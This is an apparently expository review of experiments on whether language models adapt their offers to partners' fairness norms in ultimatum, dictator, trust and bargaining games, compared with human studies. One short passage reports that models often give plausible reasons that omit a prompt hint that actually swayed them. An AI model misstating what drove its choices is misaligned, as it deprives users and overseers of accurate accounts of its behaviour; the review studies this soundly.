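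The splits that the partner observes should include some that are too generous. A bystander who objects when someone keeps 80% may object to selfishness or to inequality. *Observing others give & take* separated these motives by including people who gave away more than half. Observers punished the selfish most, but they also punished the over-generous more often than those who split equally, so both motives were at work. A model that has seen the partner punish someone for giving away 70% has reason to offer that partner half and no more. Some doubt remains, because the model could still copy numbers from the observed splits, and people may hold others to standards that they don't apply to their own dealings.

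A model can also fail a transfer test because the two games have too little in common. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences and error patterns from their play in one game, then used the estimates to predict their choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as good as those made by assuming that models play optimally for their assigned preferences, but how good they were depended on the source game. For example, estimates from a common-resource game gave better predictions of choices in a public goods game for two of the three models and slightly worse ones for the third. If statistical estimates transfer this unevenly, one failed transfer is weak evidence that a model never inferred the partner's norm.

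### How people take on another person's aversion to inequality

Psychologists have run a version of this experiment with people. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, recruited 200 Americans online and had them accept or refuse offers ranging from 10% to 90%. Next, the participants made the same decisions on behalf of another person, the "Teacher", and found out after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. They made 20 such decisions for each of the five sizes of offer. At the end, they decided for themselves again. (The Teacher and the proposers were fictitious.)

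For half of the participants, the Teacher wanted to refuse only offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. For the other half, the Teacher also wanted to refuse offers of 70% and 90%, which gave the proposer less. People seldom do this, because refusing 90% means giving up most of the money for the sake of equality. Such refusals are therefore a good test, since participants who start making them probably didn't have the habit before the experiment.

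Participants with the stricter Teacher took on some of its aversion. Their refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70%, and by 15 points more for offers of 90%. Their fairness ratings of these offers, on a seven-point scale, fell by 0.86 and 1.04 points relative to the other group. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how their responses to even splits changed, so the stricter Teacher hadn't made people refuse everything.

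To find out how the participants were learning, Zhang and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the participants' choices. In the simplest models, a learner discovers separately for each size of offer whether the Teacher prefers to accept or refuse. In another model, the learner estimates the Teacher's envy and guilt, the α and β of the Fehr–Schmidt utility function, and revises both after each reply. This preference-inference model fitted best. *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), which reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that people become more punitive after seeing another person's desire to punish. The simpler kind of model described those results reasonably well, so the experiment couldn't show whether people had inferred anything.

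A second experiment, with another 200 people, tested inference more directly. Participants got no feedback about offers of 10% or 90%, but could learn from the Teacher's responses to offers of 30% and 70%. Someone who learns each response separately has no reason to change how they treat a 90% offer. Yet the refusal rate for 90% offers rose by 12 percentage points more with the stricter Teacher than with the other.

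This result is weaker than the first experiment's because about half of the difference between the groups came from participants who became more willing to accept 90% offers. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the change within each group. Refusals of these offers rose by about 6 points with the stricter Teacher, which was not quite statistically significant, and fell by about 6 points with the other. The published version acknowledges that the study lacked a neutral control group. In the first experiment, refusals rose by 9 and 12 points in the group with the stricter Teacher and barely changed in the other group.

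Going from 70% to 90% is also a fairly short step, since the rule "refuse anything above half" covers both. And the participants learned what to refuse, which doesn't tell us what they would have offered. People may also conform without inferring much. Brown University's *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* (2019) describes five experiments with almost 400 participants in which learning the preferences of just a few others raised recommended punishments by 40%. So human behavior isn't a pure example of norm inference to compare a language model with.

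The design would transfer easily to language models. An experimenter could measure a model's thresholds in a fresh conversation, give it the Teacher's feedback in another, and then measure the thresholds again with the feedback still in the prompt. Adding a dictator game at the end would show whether the Teacher's standard also affects how much the model gives.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

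A model can write a plausible explanation for a $4 offer whatever actually led to the number. So although it would be much simpler to ask the model why it offered $4, or to read the reasoning it writes before answering, a statement like "this partner insists on at least 40%" doesn't establish that the model inferred a norm.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models often justified their answers without acknowledging a bias in the prompt that had influenced them. When reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The $4 in a negotiation history could act as such a hint.

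The reasoning is still relevant, though. Das and Dube found that deleting certain sentences from their model's reasoning changed what it was likely to write next. The model's belief about its partner also tended to settle before its decision did. But the written reasoning was incomplete. When Das and Dube decoded the model's internal activations, they found signs of concepts, such as exploitation, that the model put into words only later or never. These results come from one fairly small model playing one game, but they suggest that the text contains only part of the process.

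An experimenter can still treat a model's stated reason as a prediction about its behavior. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the model's behavior changes as its reasoning implies. If the model's stated reason for offering $4 is that the partner refused $3, the experimenter can rerun the conversation with the $3 accepted. If the offer stays at $4, the refusal wasn't the reason. If the offer drops to $3, the refusal mattered, but a model that follows the raise-after-rejection rule would also have offered $3.

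## Do models change their offers after acceptances and rejections?

Models acting as proposers usually raise their offers after a refusal, and some plan to lower them after a run of acceptances. A simple rule, such as adding a fixed amount after each refusal, would produce most of these changes. The exceptions come from games in which the responder refuses offers that are too generous, so raising the offer can't help.

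### Rules written before the first offer

Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game, dividing a new dollar in each round. Each player had a greedy or fair personality. In one version, a single model wrote both sides of the game. In the other, two separate agents exchanged messages without knowing each other's personality. Every player wrote down a strategy before the first round.

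One fair proposer planned to start at $0.50, drop to $0.40 if the responder accepted several offers in a row, and add $0.10 after any rejection. It then offered $0.50 three times and $0.40 twice. The responder, whose plan set a minimum of $0.40, accepted all five offers. A greedy proposer planned to start at $0.10 and add about $0.05 after each rejection, up to the point where it would rather get nothing. Its plan didn't cover what to do if the responder accepted.

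These plans contain the raise-after-rejection rule almost word for word. A model's stated reasons are usually weak evidence of why it acts, but these agents wrote their plans before making any offers, and Sreedhar and Chilton found no departures from them in the two-agent games. The agents had therefore decided how to react to a refusal before they knew anything about the partner. Their later offers did depend on the partner's replies, so this is in-context adjustment, but it doesn't require the agents to understand why the partner refused.

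The plan to drop to $0.40 is also reasonable for a proposer that cares only about money. After the responder has accepted $0.50 three times, the proposer can offer $0.40 in the last two rounds. If the responder accepts both offers, the proposer earns $2.70 over the five rounds, compared with $2.50 for always offering half. If the responder rejects the first $0.40 offer, the proposer returns to half in the fifth round and earns only $2.00. The cut therefore has higher expected earnings when the chance that the responder will take $0.40 is above 71%. In the $10 game described earlier, about 82% of the responders who accept half also accept 40%, so if people treat $1 the same way, the cut slightly raises the proposer's expected earnings.

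With GPT-4, the two-agent version matched human play in 87.5% of 40 games, and the single-model version in 50%. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 82.5% and 42.5%, respectively. Sreedhar and Chilton counted play as human-like if the proposer kept its offer roughly steady after an acceptance and raised it slightly after a rejection. An agent that mechanically adds ten cents after each rejection would meet this standard, while one that works out that its partner wants half and immediately offers it might fail, so the higher figures aren't good evidence that the agents adapt to a partner the way people do.

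The match rates also depend on how much the players needed to adjust. GPT-4 scored 100% in both versions when both players were fair, but those games required little adjustment because a fair proposer opens near an even split and a fair responder accepts it. The versions differed most when both players were greedy, with the two agents matching human play in 80% of games and the single model in 10%. Most of the single model's errors were in the strategies it wrote, often because a proposer had no plan for one of the possible replies.

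### Five chances to divide the same $10

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, two players had up to five rounds to agree on how to split a single pot of $10. The game ended when the responder accepted, and if it refused five times, both players got nothing. The main experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two Llama models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before. Each player was greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. Each model played ten games for every combination of pairing and one of five reasoning instructions, for a total of 2,700 games.

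The prompt defined a greedy person as one who cares only about themselves, a fair person as one willing to share equally, and a selfless person as one willing to give everything to others. Players kept their personalities private. The proposer was told to maximize its share but to stay very consistent with its assigned personality.

Only the fifth round is a real ultimatum. In the first four, a responder who refuses loses nothing if the players agree later, and so may just be waiting for a better offer.

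Cheap refusals also give the proposer a good reason to start low. With the acceptance rates from the earlier $10 game, and responders who take the first offer that meets their threshold, a proposer that offers $3, then $4, then $5 earns $6.04 on average, compared with $4.80 for a single offer of $5. So a proposer with no concept of fairness should do roughly what the raise-after-rejection rule says. (A responder who sees this coming should hold out until the last round.)

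Pairs of fair players always reached a deal. Greedy proposers reached one with 95% of selfless responders and 93.7% of greedy ones. The 93.7% is surprising because a greedy responder was supposed to want at least 60%. But in the DeepSeek model's games, greedy responders accepted an average of $1.20 to $2.90, usually in the first or second round. They seem to have acted as if greed meant taking whatever money was available.

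Fair proposers had more trouble with greedy responders, reaching a deal in only about 80% of games. When the prompt gave no instruction about reasoning, the two Llama models reached deals in just 20% and 10% of games. Fair proposers also didn't always raise their offers after a refusal. Under four of the five reasoning instructions, o3-mini's games in this pairing lasted three rounds or more on average, yet the responder ended up with between $5.00 and $5.20. In the GPT-4o family, some fair proposers gave a greedy responder about $6 within two or three rounds. The instruction to be fair apparently kept o3-mini close to an even split but didn't stop some GPT-4o models from conceding more.

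### How newer models retreat from a greedy opening

The small test of newer models covered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano. For each condition, the researchers report the average number of rounds, the final payouts, and how far the opening, accepted and refused offers were from the target for the assigned personality.

That is enough to reconstruct part of the path of offers. A fair responder's target is $5. If the refused offers were on average $2.50 away from that target and none was above it, they averaged $2.50. The table shows this calculation for greedy proposers given no instruction about reasoning, all of whom opened by keeping at least $7.

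| Proposer | Average offer a fair responder refused | Average offer a fair responder accepted | Average offer a greedy responder refused | Average offer a greedy responder accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.85 | $5.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.55 | $5.00 | $2.40 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $1.22 | $2.60 | $2.18 | $1.75 |

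All 20 of Claude's games in the table ended in the fifth round. Selfless responders accepted Claude's opening offer of $1. The proposer doesn't know its partner's personality when it opens, so Claude presumably offered fair and greedy responders about $1 as well. The other three refused offers must then have averaged about $3. Offers of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 would fit these figures exactly, and so would $1, $3, $3, $3 and $5.

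*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, by contrast, describes Claude as proposing an even split to fair and greedy responders, and treats this as a failure to play the greedy role. It tentatively attributes such failures to cooperative training. But Claude reached the even split at the end of those games, after four refusals. With a selfless responder, who didn't resist, the same proposer kept about $9. The partner's refusals therefore explain the even split at least as well as a built-in tendency to cooperate does.

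Some of the explanations from the previous section don't fit Claude's games. The responder never makes an offer, so Claude had no offer to copy. Anchoring on the last number would have kept Claude's offers near $1. A 50% default can't explain the opening offer, although it could explain why the last offer was exactly $5. The raise-after-rejection rule, strategic adjustment and norm inference all remain possible.

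Comparing the two kinds of responder doesn't settle the question. A greedy responder was supposed to hold out for $6 and a fair one for $5, but Claude's proposer gave both $5. Both responders refused every offer until the fifth round, so Claude couldn't tell from their replies that they had different standards of fairness. GPT-5.2 gave greedy responders slightly more than half on average, but it could have done so just by continuing to raise its offers after they refused $5.

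GPT-5.4 nano's greedy responders refused offers averaging $2.18 and accepted offers averaging $1.75, so they can't all have had the same fixed threshold. When a language model plays both sides, a deal may come from the proposer learning what the responder wants or from the responder giving up. Using a scripted responder with a constant threshold would rule out the responder giving up.

### When the responder refuses too much money

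The selfless proposers provide a clearer test, because a fair responder may object to getting more than half. Without a reasoning instruction, Claude's selfless proposer offered a fair responder all $10. The responder usually refused, and the proposer repeated the offer until the responder accepted, after 4.6 rounds on average. With a selfless responder, the same pattern continued to the fifth round in every game.

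Over these 20 games, responders refused 76 times and Claude never changed its offer. The offers must all have been the same, because both the refused and the accepted ones were as far from the responder's target as possible. A proposer who understood that the fair responder wanted equal shares, and was willing to act on it, would have offered $5. Even a proposer who only wanted a deal might have tried a different amount after several refusals.

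The prompt may partly explain why refusals did not change Claude's offer. It defined a selfless person as willing to give everything away and told Claude to stay consistent with that. Claude could have understood the refusals and stayed in character anyway, so the result does not show that it failed to infer the partner's norm.

The offers did change when the prompt instead asked Claude to describe its own state of mind and its partner's before each move. With this prompt, games with a fair responder lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Refused offers averaged about $9.60 and accepted ones $7.00. Every opening offer gave the responder at least $7, so Claude lowered its offer after a refusal in at least some games.

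The raise-after-rejection rule can't explain a lower offer after a very generous one is refused. The proposer has to treat that refusal as a reason to give less, which is what a partner who dislikes inequality in either direction would want. But the proposer could also be returning to a default of 50%, and ten games per instruction is very little data. A follow-up could use a responder that wants exactly 60%, to see whether the offers stop at $6 or continue down to $5.

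### Does thinking about the partner help?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants and intends. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* tested whether prompting models to use it changes how they bargain, comparing five conditions. One gave no reasoning instruction, and another asked the model to think step by step. The other three asked it to consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

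The researchers then measured how close each offer or decision came to what they expected from a person with the assigned personality. In an ordinary regression, proposers who had described the partner's state of mind made opening offers about $0.16 closer to this target than those who had thought step by step. But proposers given no reasoning instruction were also $0.14 closer than the step-by-step group, so describing the partner's state of mind brought opening offers only about $0.02 closer than no instruction did.

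The ordinary regression also treats all the games as independent, although they come in sets of ten that share the same model, personalities and instruction. Games within a set tend to be similar, so ten of them contain less information than ten unrelated games. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each of the 270 sets its own baseline. Seven of the eight statistically significant effects of reasoning instructions were no longer significant in this model. The effects of the assigned personalities were larger, and most remained significant.

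Describing the partner's state of mind improved opening offers, and this was the only effect that survived. A proposer makes its opening offer before the responder has done anything, so the improvement can't be a response to acceptances or rejections. The target also depends on the proposer's own personality, so a greedy proposer scores perfectly by keeping $7 or more, even if it has completely misjudged its partner.

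Three of the researchers read 162 samples of the written reasoning and judged whether each offer or decision followed from the reasoning, and whether it suited the assigned personality. They agreed fairly well on the first question and much less on the second. Neither question measures whether a proposer guessed its partner's personality correctly. Because the researchers had assigned the personalities, they could score the guesses after each refusal and see whether the guesses improved.

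Payoffs alone are an even less direct measure of whether models adjust their offers. NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform where language models bargain with each other, includes a multi-turn ultimatum game and compares models by win rate and payoff. A model might earn more because it understands its partner, or because it concedes less to a partner that gives in easily.

### People, GPT-4o and a Bayesian trader

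In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with a program written to learn from refusals. Three players trade colored chips, starting with ten of each color. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a different private value for every other color, between $0.10 and $1.00. On each turn, one player proposes a trade and the other two accept or decline. Each player proposes three times.

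The researchers ran the game with two, three and four colors. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the program the same starting values as the people, but each group of three contained only one type of player. The table gives the gains from trade as a share of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off.

| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
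| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, but it traded very differently. In its accepted proposals, it gave an average of 1.7 to 1.8 chips for each chip it asked for, while people gave 1.0 to 1.2. With three colors, GPT-4o earned an average of $0.44 from each accepted proposal it made, while people earned $1.21 and the program earned $3.17. GPT-4o's concessions didn't lower the group's total, because whatever the proposer gave up went to another copy of GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues report that GPT-4o's proposals were usually accepted, people's were accepted less often, and the program's were frequently refused.

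To learn from refusals, the program keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming that the others accept any trade that benefits them. After a refusal, it deletes every value that would have led them to accept.

Suppose blue chips are worth $0.90 each to the program, and it is trading for five of them. Its best first offer is four green chips, worth $2.00. Another player should accept if blue chips are worth less than $0.40 each to them, and there is a 56% chance that this is true of at least one of the two other players. If both refuse, the program infers that blue chips are worth at least $0.40 each to both of them. Offering five green chips would now succeed only 31% of the time, for an expected gain of $0.61. Offering six would succeed 56% of the time, for an expected gain of $0.83,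 and offering seven would have an expected gain of $0.75. The program therefore skips five and offers six, basing the size of the increase on what the refusals revealed about the other players' values.

Comparing GPT-4o's next proposal after a refusal with this calculation would show how well it learns from the reply. The published comparison instead pools the proposals from all nine turns. In the three-color game, GPT-4o offered 0.9 chips for each chip it requested in refused proposals, compared with 1.8 in accepted ones. This doesn't show that GPT-4o became more generous after a refusal, because its generosity could have varied from turn to turn for unrelated reasons.

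Two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for one other chip about 90% of the time. Because they made nearly the same offer on every turn, they can't have been responding much to the replies.

The program's success also depends on its assumption about why players refuse. People in this game tended to trade chips in equal numbers, and some said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. A player who values blue chips at $0.30 each might turn down four green for five blue because the numbers are unequal. The program would then permanently rule out any value below $0.40, including the true one, and offer six green chips when five would have been enough.

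## Do models adjust when the partner has no power to reject?

In the previous section's games, a proposer lost money if it ignored a refusal, so a model could have changed its offer only to earn more. In a dictator game the partner can't refuse, so giving it the 40% it insists on earns the dictator nothing in that round. Many models give even a stranger about half, so a large gift alone doesn't show that a model is adjusting to its partner. If the gift changes with the partner's behavior, though, strategy is a poor explanation for the change.

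A model can still profit from generosity if play continues. Suppose two players take turns dividing $10, and the partner always gives back the amount it last received. A model that gives $4 gets $4 back the next round, so giving loses it money only in the last round. It is therefore cleaner to test the model in a round it knows is the last, or with a new partner who hasn't seen the earlier rounds. If the model gives its old partner 40% in the last round, it may be respecting that partner's standard. If it gives a new partner 40%, it has either adopted the standard or is repeating the number.

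Most of the evidence comes from trust games, whose two roles need separate treatment. The receiver is in a dictator's position because the sender has to accept whatever the receiver returns. The sender risks losing money, so it has a financial reason to send more to a partner who returns more.

### Rewarding kindness when the game is about to end

Leng and Yuan (2023) ran the earliest systematic test, now mainly of historical interest, in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* They gave eight models a two-round dictator game. A simulated partner first made a choice that either helped or hurt the model. The model then chose between two divisions of points, and the game ended. Each player could get 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, and the division that was better for the partner was never better for the model. For example, the model might choose between keeping 400 points and giving the partner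 200, or keeping 200 and giving the partner 400.

Leng and Yuan measured reciprocity as the probability of choosing the division that favored the partner after a helpful act, minus the same probability after a harmful one. Seven of the models showed reciprocity, and it was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the Llama models and Mixtral, the difference was at most about 20 percentage points. Only Mistral 7B showed no significant difference.

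Strategic adjustment doesn't explain this result, because the model could not gain anything in a later round. Copying a number doesn't explain it either, because the payoffs varied across games. But a model could get the same result by copying the type of move, answering help with help and harm with harm. Rewarding kindness also differs from working out what the partner considers fair. A partner who always wants the largest combined payoff will sometimes help the model and sometimes hurt it, and the model's choice between two divisions doesn't show whether it has noticed that rule.

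In another version, the model saw the partner help or hurt a third player instead. Several models, including GPT-3.5, responded about as strongly as when the partner had helped or hurt them, whereas people usually care more about how they were treated themselves. These models were apparently responding to evidence that the partner was kind or unkind, rather than repaying the partner for how it had treated them.

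A later OpenAI model reacted less to bad treatment. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. As the second player, GPT-4o kept cooperating even when the first had defected, although defecting would have given it a higher payoff and there was no later round to gain from. Its choices also barely changed when the payoffs did, so its cooperation looks more like a strong default than a response to the partner. The two experiments used different games and prompts, so they don't show that reciprocity declined from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

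### How receivers repay what they were sent

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot before Gemini) with 82 women from an earlier laboratory experiment. Both players start with 12 points. The sender gives the receiver 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns any part of its new total. The players played one round, or six with the same partner. In a third version, a die roll after each round could end the game early.

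In the one-shot game, the models and the people all sent about half of their points. The models returned 23% to 32% of what they held, compared with 17% for people, so they were more generous in the purest dictator role. In the first round of the six-round game, Claude sent over 60% of its points, about as much as people did, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard still sent about half. People returned 34% in that round, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%.

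To measure adjustment, Ou and colleagues estimated how much one player's share changed with the other's. The table gives the change in percentage points for each extra point from the partner. (They label the figures correlation coefficients, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and their text interprets them as slopes.)

| Player | Receiver's response, six rounds | Receiver's response, die version | Sender's response, six rounds | Sender's response, die version |
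|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | not tested | 1.43 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Claude | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Bard | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

When a sender gave 10 percentage points more, human receivers returned about 3 points more and Claude returned 1 point more. ChatGPT-4 hardly reacted to the amount sent, although it did respond to the rules of the game, returning much more in the six-round version than in the one-shot one.

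These slopes are easy to overinterpret, even when the receivers are human. A receiver who always equalizes the final payoffs returns 33% of its points after a transfer of 4, 44% after a transfer of 8, and 50% after a transfer of 12. This produces a slope of about 0.25 even though the receiver applies the same rule to everyone and isn't adjusting to the partner. Human receivers in a repeated game also have a reason to repay well in the early rounds, because it encourages the sender to keep sending. Estimating the slope for the last round alone would remove that reason, but receivers could still be following the equal-payoff rule.

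The near-zero slopes for the models may partly come from the setup. Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play against itself, five repeated games per request, so no model faced an independent partner. In Sreedhar and Chilton's ultimatum experiments, a single model writing both sides also behaved less like people than two separate agents did. The amounts in Ou and colleagues' games varied little from round to round, so the models rarely met a partner who suddenly became stingy. They collected the data through the companies' websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the chatbots are nearly three years old.

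The results also differed between almost identical games. When told to be unselfish, ChatGPT-4 had a receiver's slope of 0.28 in the die version, close to the human figure, but only 0.03 in the fixed six-round game. Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional signs of adjustment in models without an assigned personality were probably random.

A newer model responded more clearly to an example. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed GPT-4.1 a single exchange from an earlier pair of players and then asked it to act as the receiver. They compared its returns with those of a Bayesian learner, who starts with a belief about the usual return, updates it using the example, and returns the updated estimate. If the learner starts with belief parameters α and β, and the earlier receiver returned *y* out of 3*x* dollars,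 the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + 3x}$$

In human trust games, receivers return 37% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If this learner starts from those figures and sees someone return all of $3, it raises its estimate to about 47%. If it sees someone return all of $24, it raises its estimate to 74%, because the larger exchange is stronger evidence. A receiver that copies the share it saw would return 100% in both cases.

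Yan and colleagues obtained GPT-4.1's own starting belief in a separate procedure. The Bayesian predictions based on that belief had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts GPT-4.1 returned and a typical error of 12 percentage points. A learner that initially considers every return equally likely comes close to copying the example. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 and a typical error of 16 points. So GPT-4.1's returns followed the example but seem to have stayed closer to a normal level than they would have if it had copied the example.

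GPT-4.1 had nothing to gain from this, since its partner could not refuse the return or reward GPT-4.1 later. But the example came from other people, so GPT-4.1 may have learned from it how receivers usually behave rather than what this sender would consider fair.

### Sending money to a partner who returns nothing

Models adjust much more as senders. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds, with $10 available in each, against a program that always returned the same share of the tripled money (0%, 50% or 100%). The researchers erased the conversation after every round and told the model only how many rounds remained and the average amounts sent and returned so far. The model therefore couldn't notice a recent change in its partner's behavior, though these partners never changed.

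Li and colleagues report earnings as a fraction of the most the sender could have made, which is enough to recover the average amount sent. If the sender transfers *x* and the receiver returns a share *f* of the tripled amount, the sender ends the round with

$$10 - x + 3fx$$

Sending money is profitable when *f* is above one third. A sender facing the 50% receiver can make at most $15 a round, so DeepSeek-R1's score of 90% means it made $13.50 and sent $7 a round on average. The table shows the same calculation for four of the models when they were instructed to maximize profit or to be helpful.

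| Sender | Profit: returns 0% | Profit: returns 50% | Profit: returns 100% | Helpful: returns 0% | Helpful: returns 50% | Helpful: returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | $4.90 | $5.50 | $1.00 | $5.50 | $6.10 |
| o1-mini | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.40 | $6.70 | $6.90 |
| o3-mini | $0 | about $0 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |

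Li and colleagues emphasize that DeepSeek-R1 tested its partner and adjusted, while the two small OpenAI reasoning models sent almost nothing when told to maximize profit. Those two models reasoned that a selfish receiver would keep everything. They got nothing back because they had sent nothing, and in later rounds they cited the lack of returns as a reason to keep sending nothing. A sender that never sends learns nothing about its partner, which is a more extreme form of the problem with always offering an even split.

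But o3-mini could adjust, and a single word in the prompt determined whether it did. When told to be helpful, it sent $9.40 a round to the partner who returned half and only $0.80 to the one who returned nothing. The $0.80 a round adds up to $8 over ten rounds, about the same as one large opening transfer followed by nothing. When told to be risk-seeking, it sent all $10 in every round to every partner, including the one who never returned anything.

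A model could make these adjustments without a concept of fairness. DeepSeek-R1 sent about as much to the partner who returned half as to the one who returned everything, although the second was far more generous. A sender interested in money would send both partners the same amount, because both return more than a third of what they receive. A strict egalitarian would have sent nothing to the partner who returned everything, because that partner ends every round with its original $10 while the sender can end up with $30. In one reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 derives the one-third rule and then discusses what people usually return in experiments.

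*Social Priors* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same point. The researchers compared versions of language models after "prosocial" and "antisocial" training. With no record of the other player's behavior, OLMo, an open model, sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. In a control, the researchers replaced the receiver's decision with a random device and showed the models a record of ten exchanges in which the device had returned money. Prosocial and antisocial models then sent nearly the same amount, $8.90 and $9.00. A random device has no standard of fairness, so these large transfers must reflect the returns the models expected.

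*Social Priors* also includes a version in which the experimenter still triples the gift but the partner can't return anything. Adding a record of how the partner treated others would make this version a much better test than an ordinary trust game, because the model could no longer use the record to predict its own earnings.

### Step-by-step compromise in pairs

Average amounts can't show how two players influence each other from one round to the next. The most detailed analysis of this influence is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which compared 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people. The players in its task share a risk and don't divide anything.

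In the task, a player chooses one of nine locations to search for food. Higher locations offer bigger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator, and capture carries a fixed penalty. Each player completes 120 trials alone and 60 with a partner. In the paired trials, both players predict the other's choice and then choose independently. The pair ends up at the midpoint of the two choices, and both get the same payoff. A player can't refuse its partner's choice, even though that choice affects its own payoff.

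The researchers gave the agents cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personas because the agents' attitudes to risk were too similar without them. Both people and agents moved toward their partners. Among people, the more cautious member of a pair moved 0.34 locations on average and the bolder one moved 0.54. Among agents, the figures were 0.67 and 0.36. The total movement was similar, about 0.9 locations for people and 1.0 for agents, but among agents the cautious member did most of the moving.

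To find out whether the players were reacting to each other, Okada and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each player's next move, with upward moves counted as positive. After a trial without a capture, the prediction is

$$\text{next move} = a + bD + rP$$

Here *D* is how far the player was above its partner, *P* is the partner's last move, and *a* is a constant, 0.17 for people and about zero for agents. A capture can change both *a* and *b*, and the regression also allows for differences between players. If *b* is negative, players move back toward their partners when they are far apart. If *r* is negative, a player tends to move down after its partner moves up, which brings them closer when the partner was below.

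| Response to | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from partner (*b*) | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| Partner's last move (*r*) | −0.147 | −0.016 (not significant) |

If the partner hadn't just moved and the predator hadn't caught the pair, a person two locations above their partner would move about 0.57 locations toward them on the next trial, while an agent would move 0.15. The agents also didn't detectably respond to their partner's last move.

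Similar averages can hide this difference because a pair can converge without exchanging concessions. An agent that moves up one location when the paired trials begin and stays there can have the same average as one that moves up gradually while its partner moves down. A cautious agent could also have moved up for the reward. In the solo trials, cautious agents earned 7.7 points per trial and risk-seeking ones earned 14.7, so most cautious agents could gain by choosing higher locations, whoever their partner was.

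The regression can also produce negative coefficients when neither player influences the other. Suppose two players ignore each other and choose at random around their favorite locations. A player who chooses an unusually high location will probably choose a lower one next time, and the high choice also increases the distance from a partner below. If both players' choices vary equally and the regression fully accounts for their favorite locations, it gives about −0.67 for distance and −0.33 for the partner's last move. The human coefficients therefore do not prove reciprocity. An agent that mostly repeats its last choice would have coefficients near zero because it seldom moves, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have made the agents more deterministic than people. Rerunning the regression with randomly reassigned partners would show how much of each coefficient arises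 by chance.

Another analysis, which does not rely on step-by-step changes, supports the same conclusion. Okada and colleagues fitted three models of choice to each player, one of which gives some weight to the location the player expects its partner to choose. That model fitted best for 68% of people and 53% of agents. The average weight on the partner was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of agents had a weight of zero or less. A negative weight means the player moves away from the partner's expected choice to pull the midpoint back toward its own preference.

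These agents probably responded less to their partners than people did, but they were all copies of one model from 2024, with assigned attitudes to risk and other agents as partners. More importantly for division games, both members always got the same payoff, so a player could learn how much risk its partner tolerated but not what share it considered fair. The same analysis would work for a dictator game with alternating roles, with gifts in place of locations, if the experimenter also reassigned the partners and analyzed the last round separately.

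## How do models respond when the partner states a principle of fairness?

A partner can say what it considers fair instead of leaving the model to learn this from refusals and returns. Suppose the partner has put $7 into a pot and the model has put in $3. The partner says, "We should split by contribution." The model then proposes a division, which the partner can refuse.

The model could treat the partner's statement as an instruction and offer $7 because someone in the conversation told it to. It could treat the statement as evidence of what the partner will accept. Or it could weigh the statement as an argument and decide for itself whether contributions should count.

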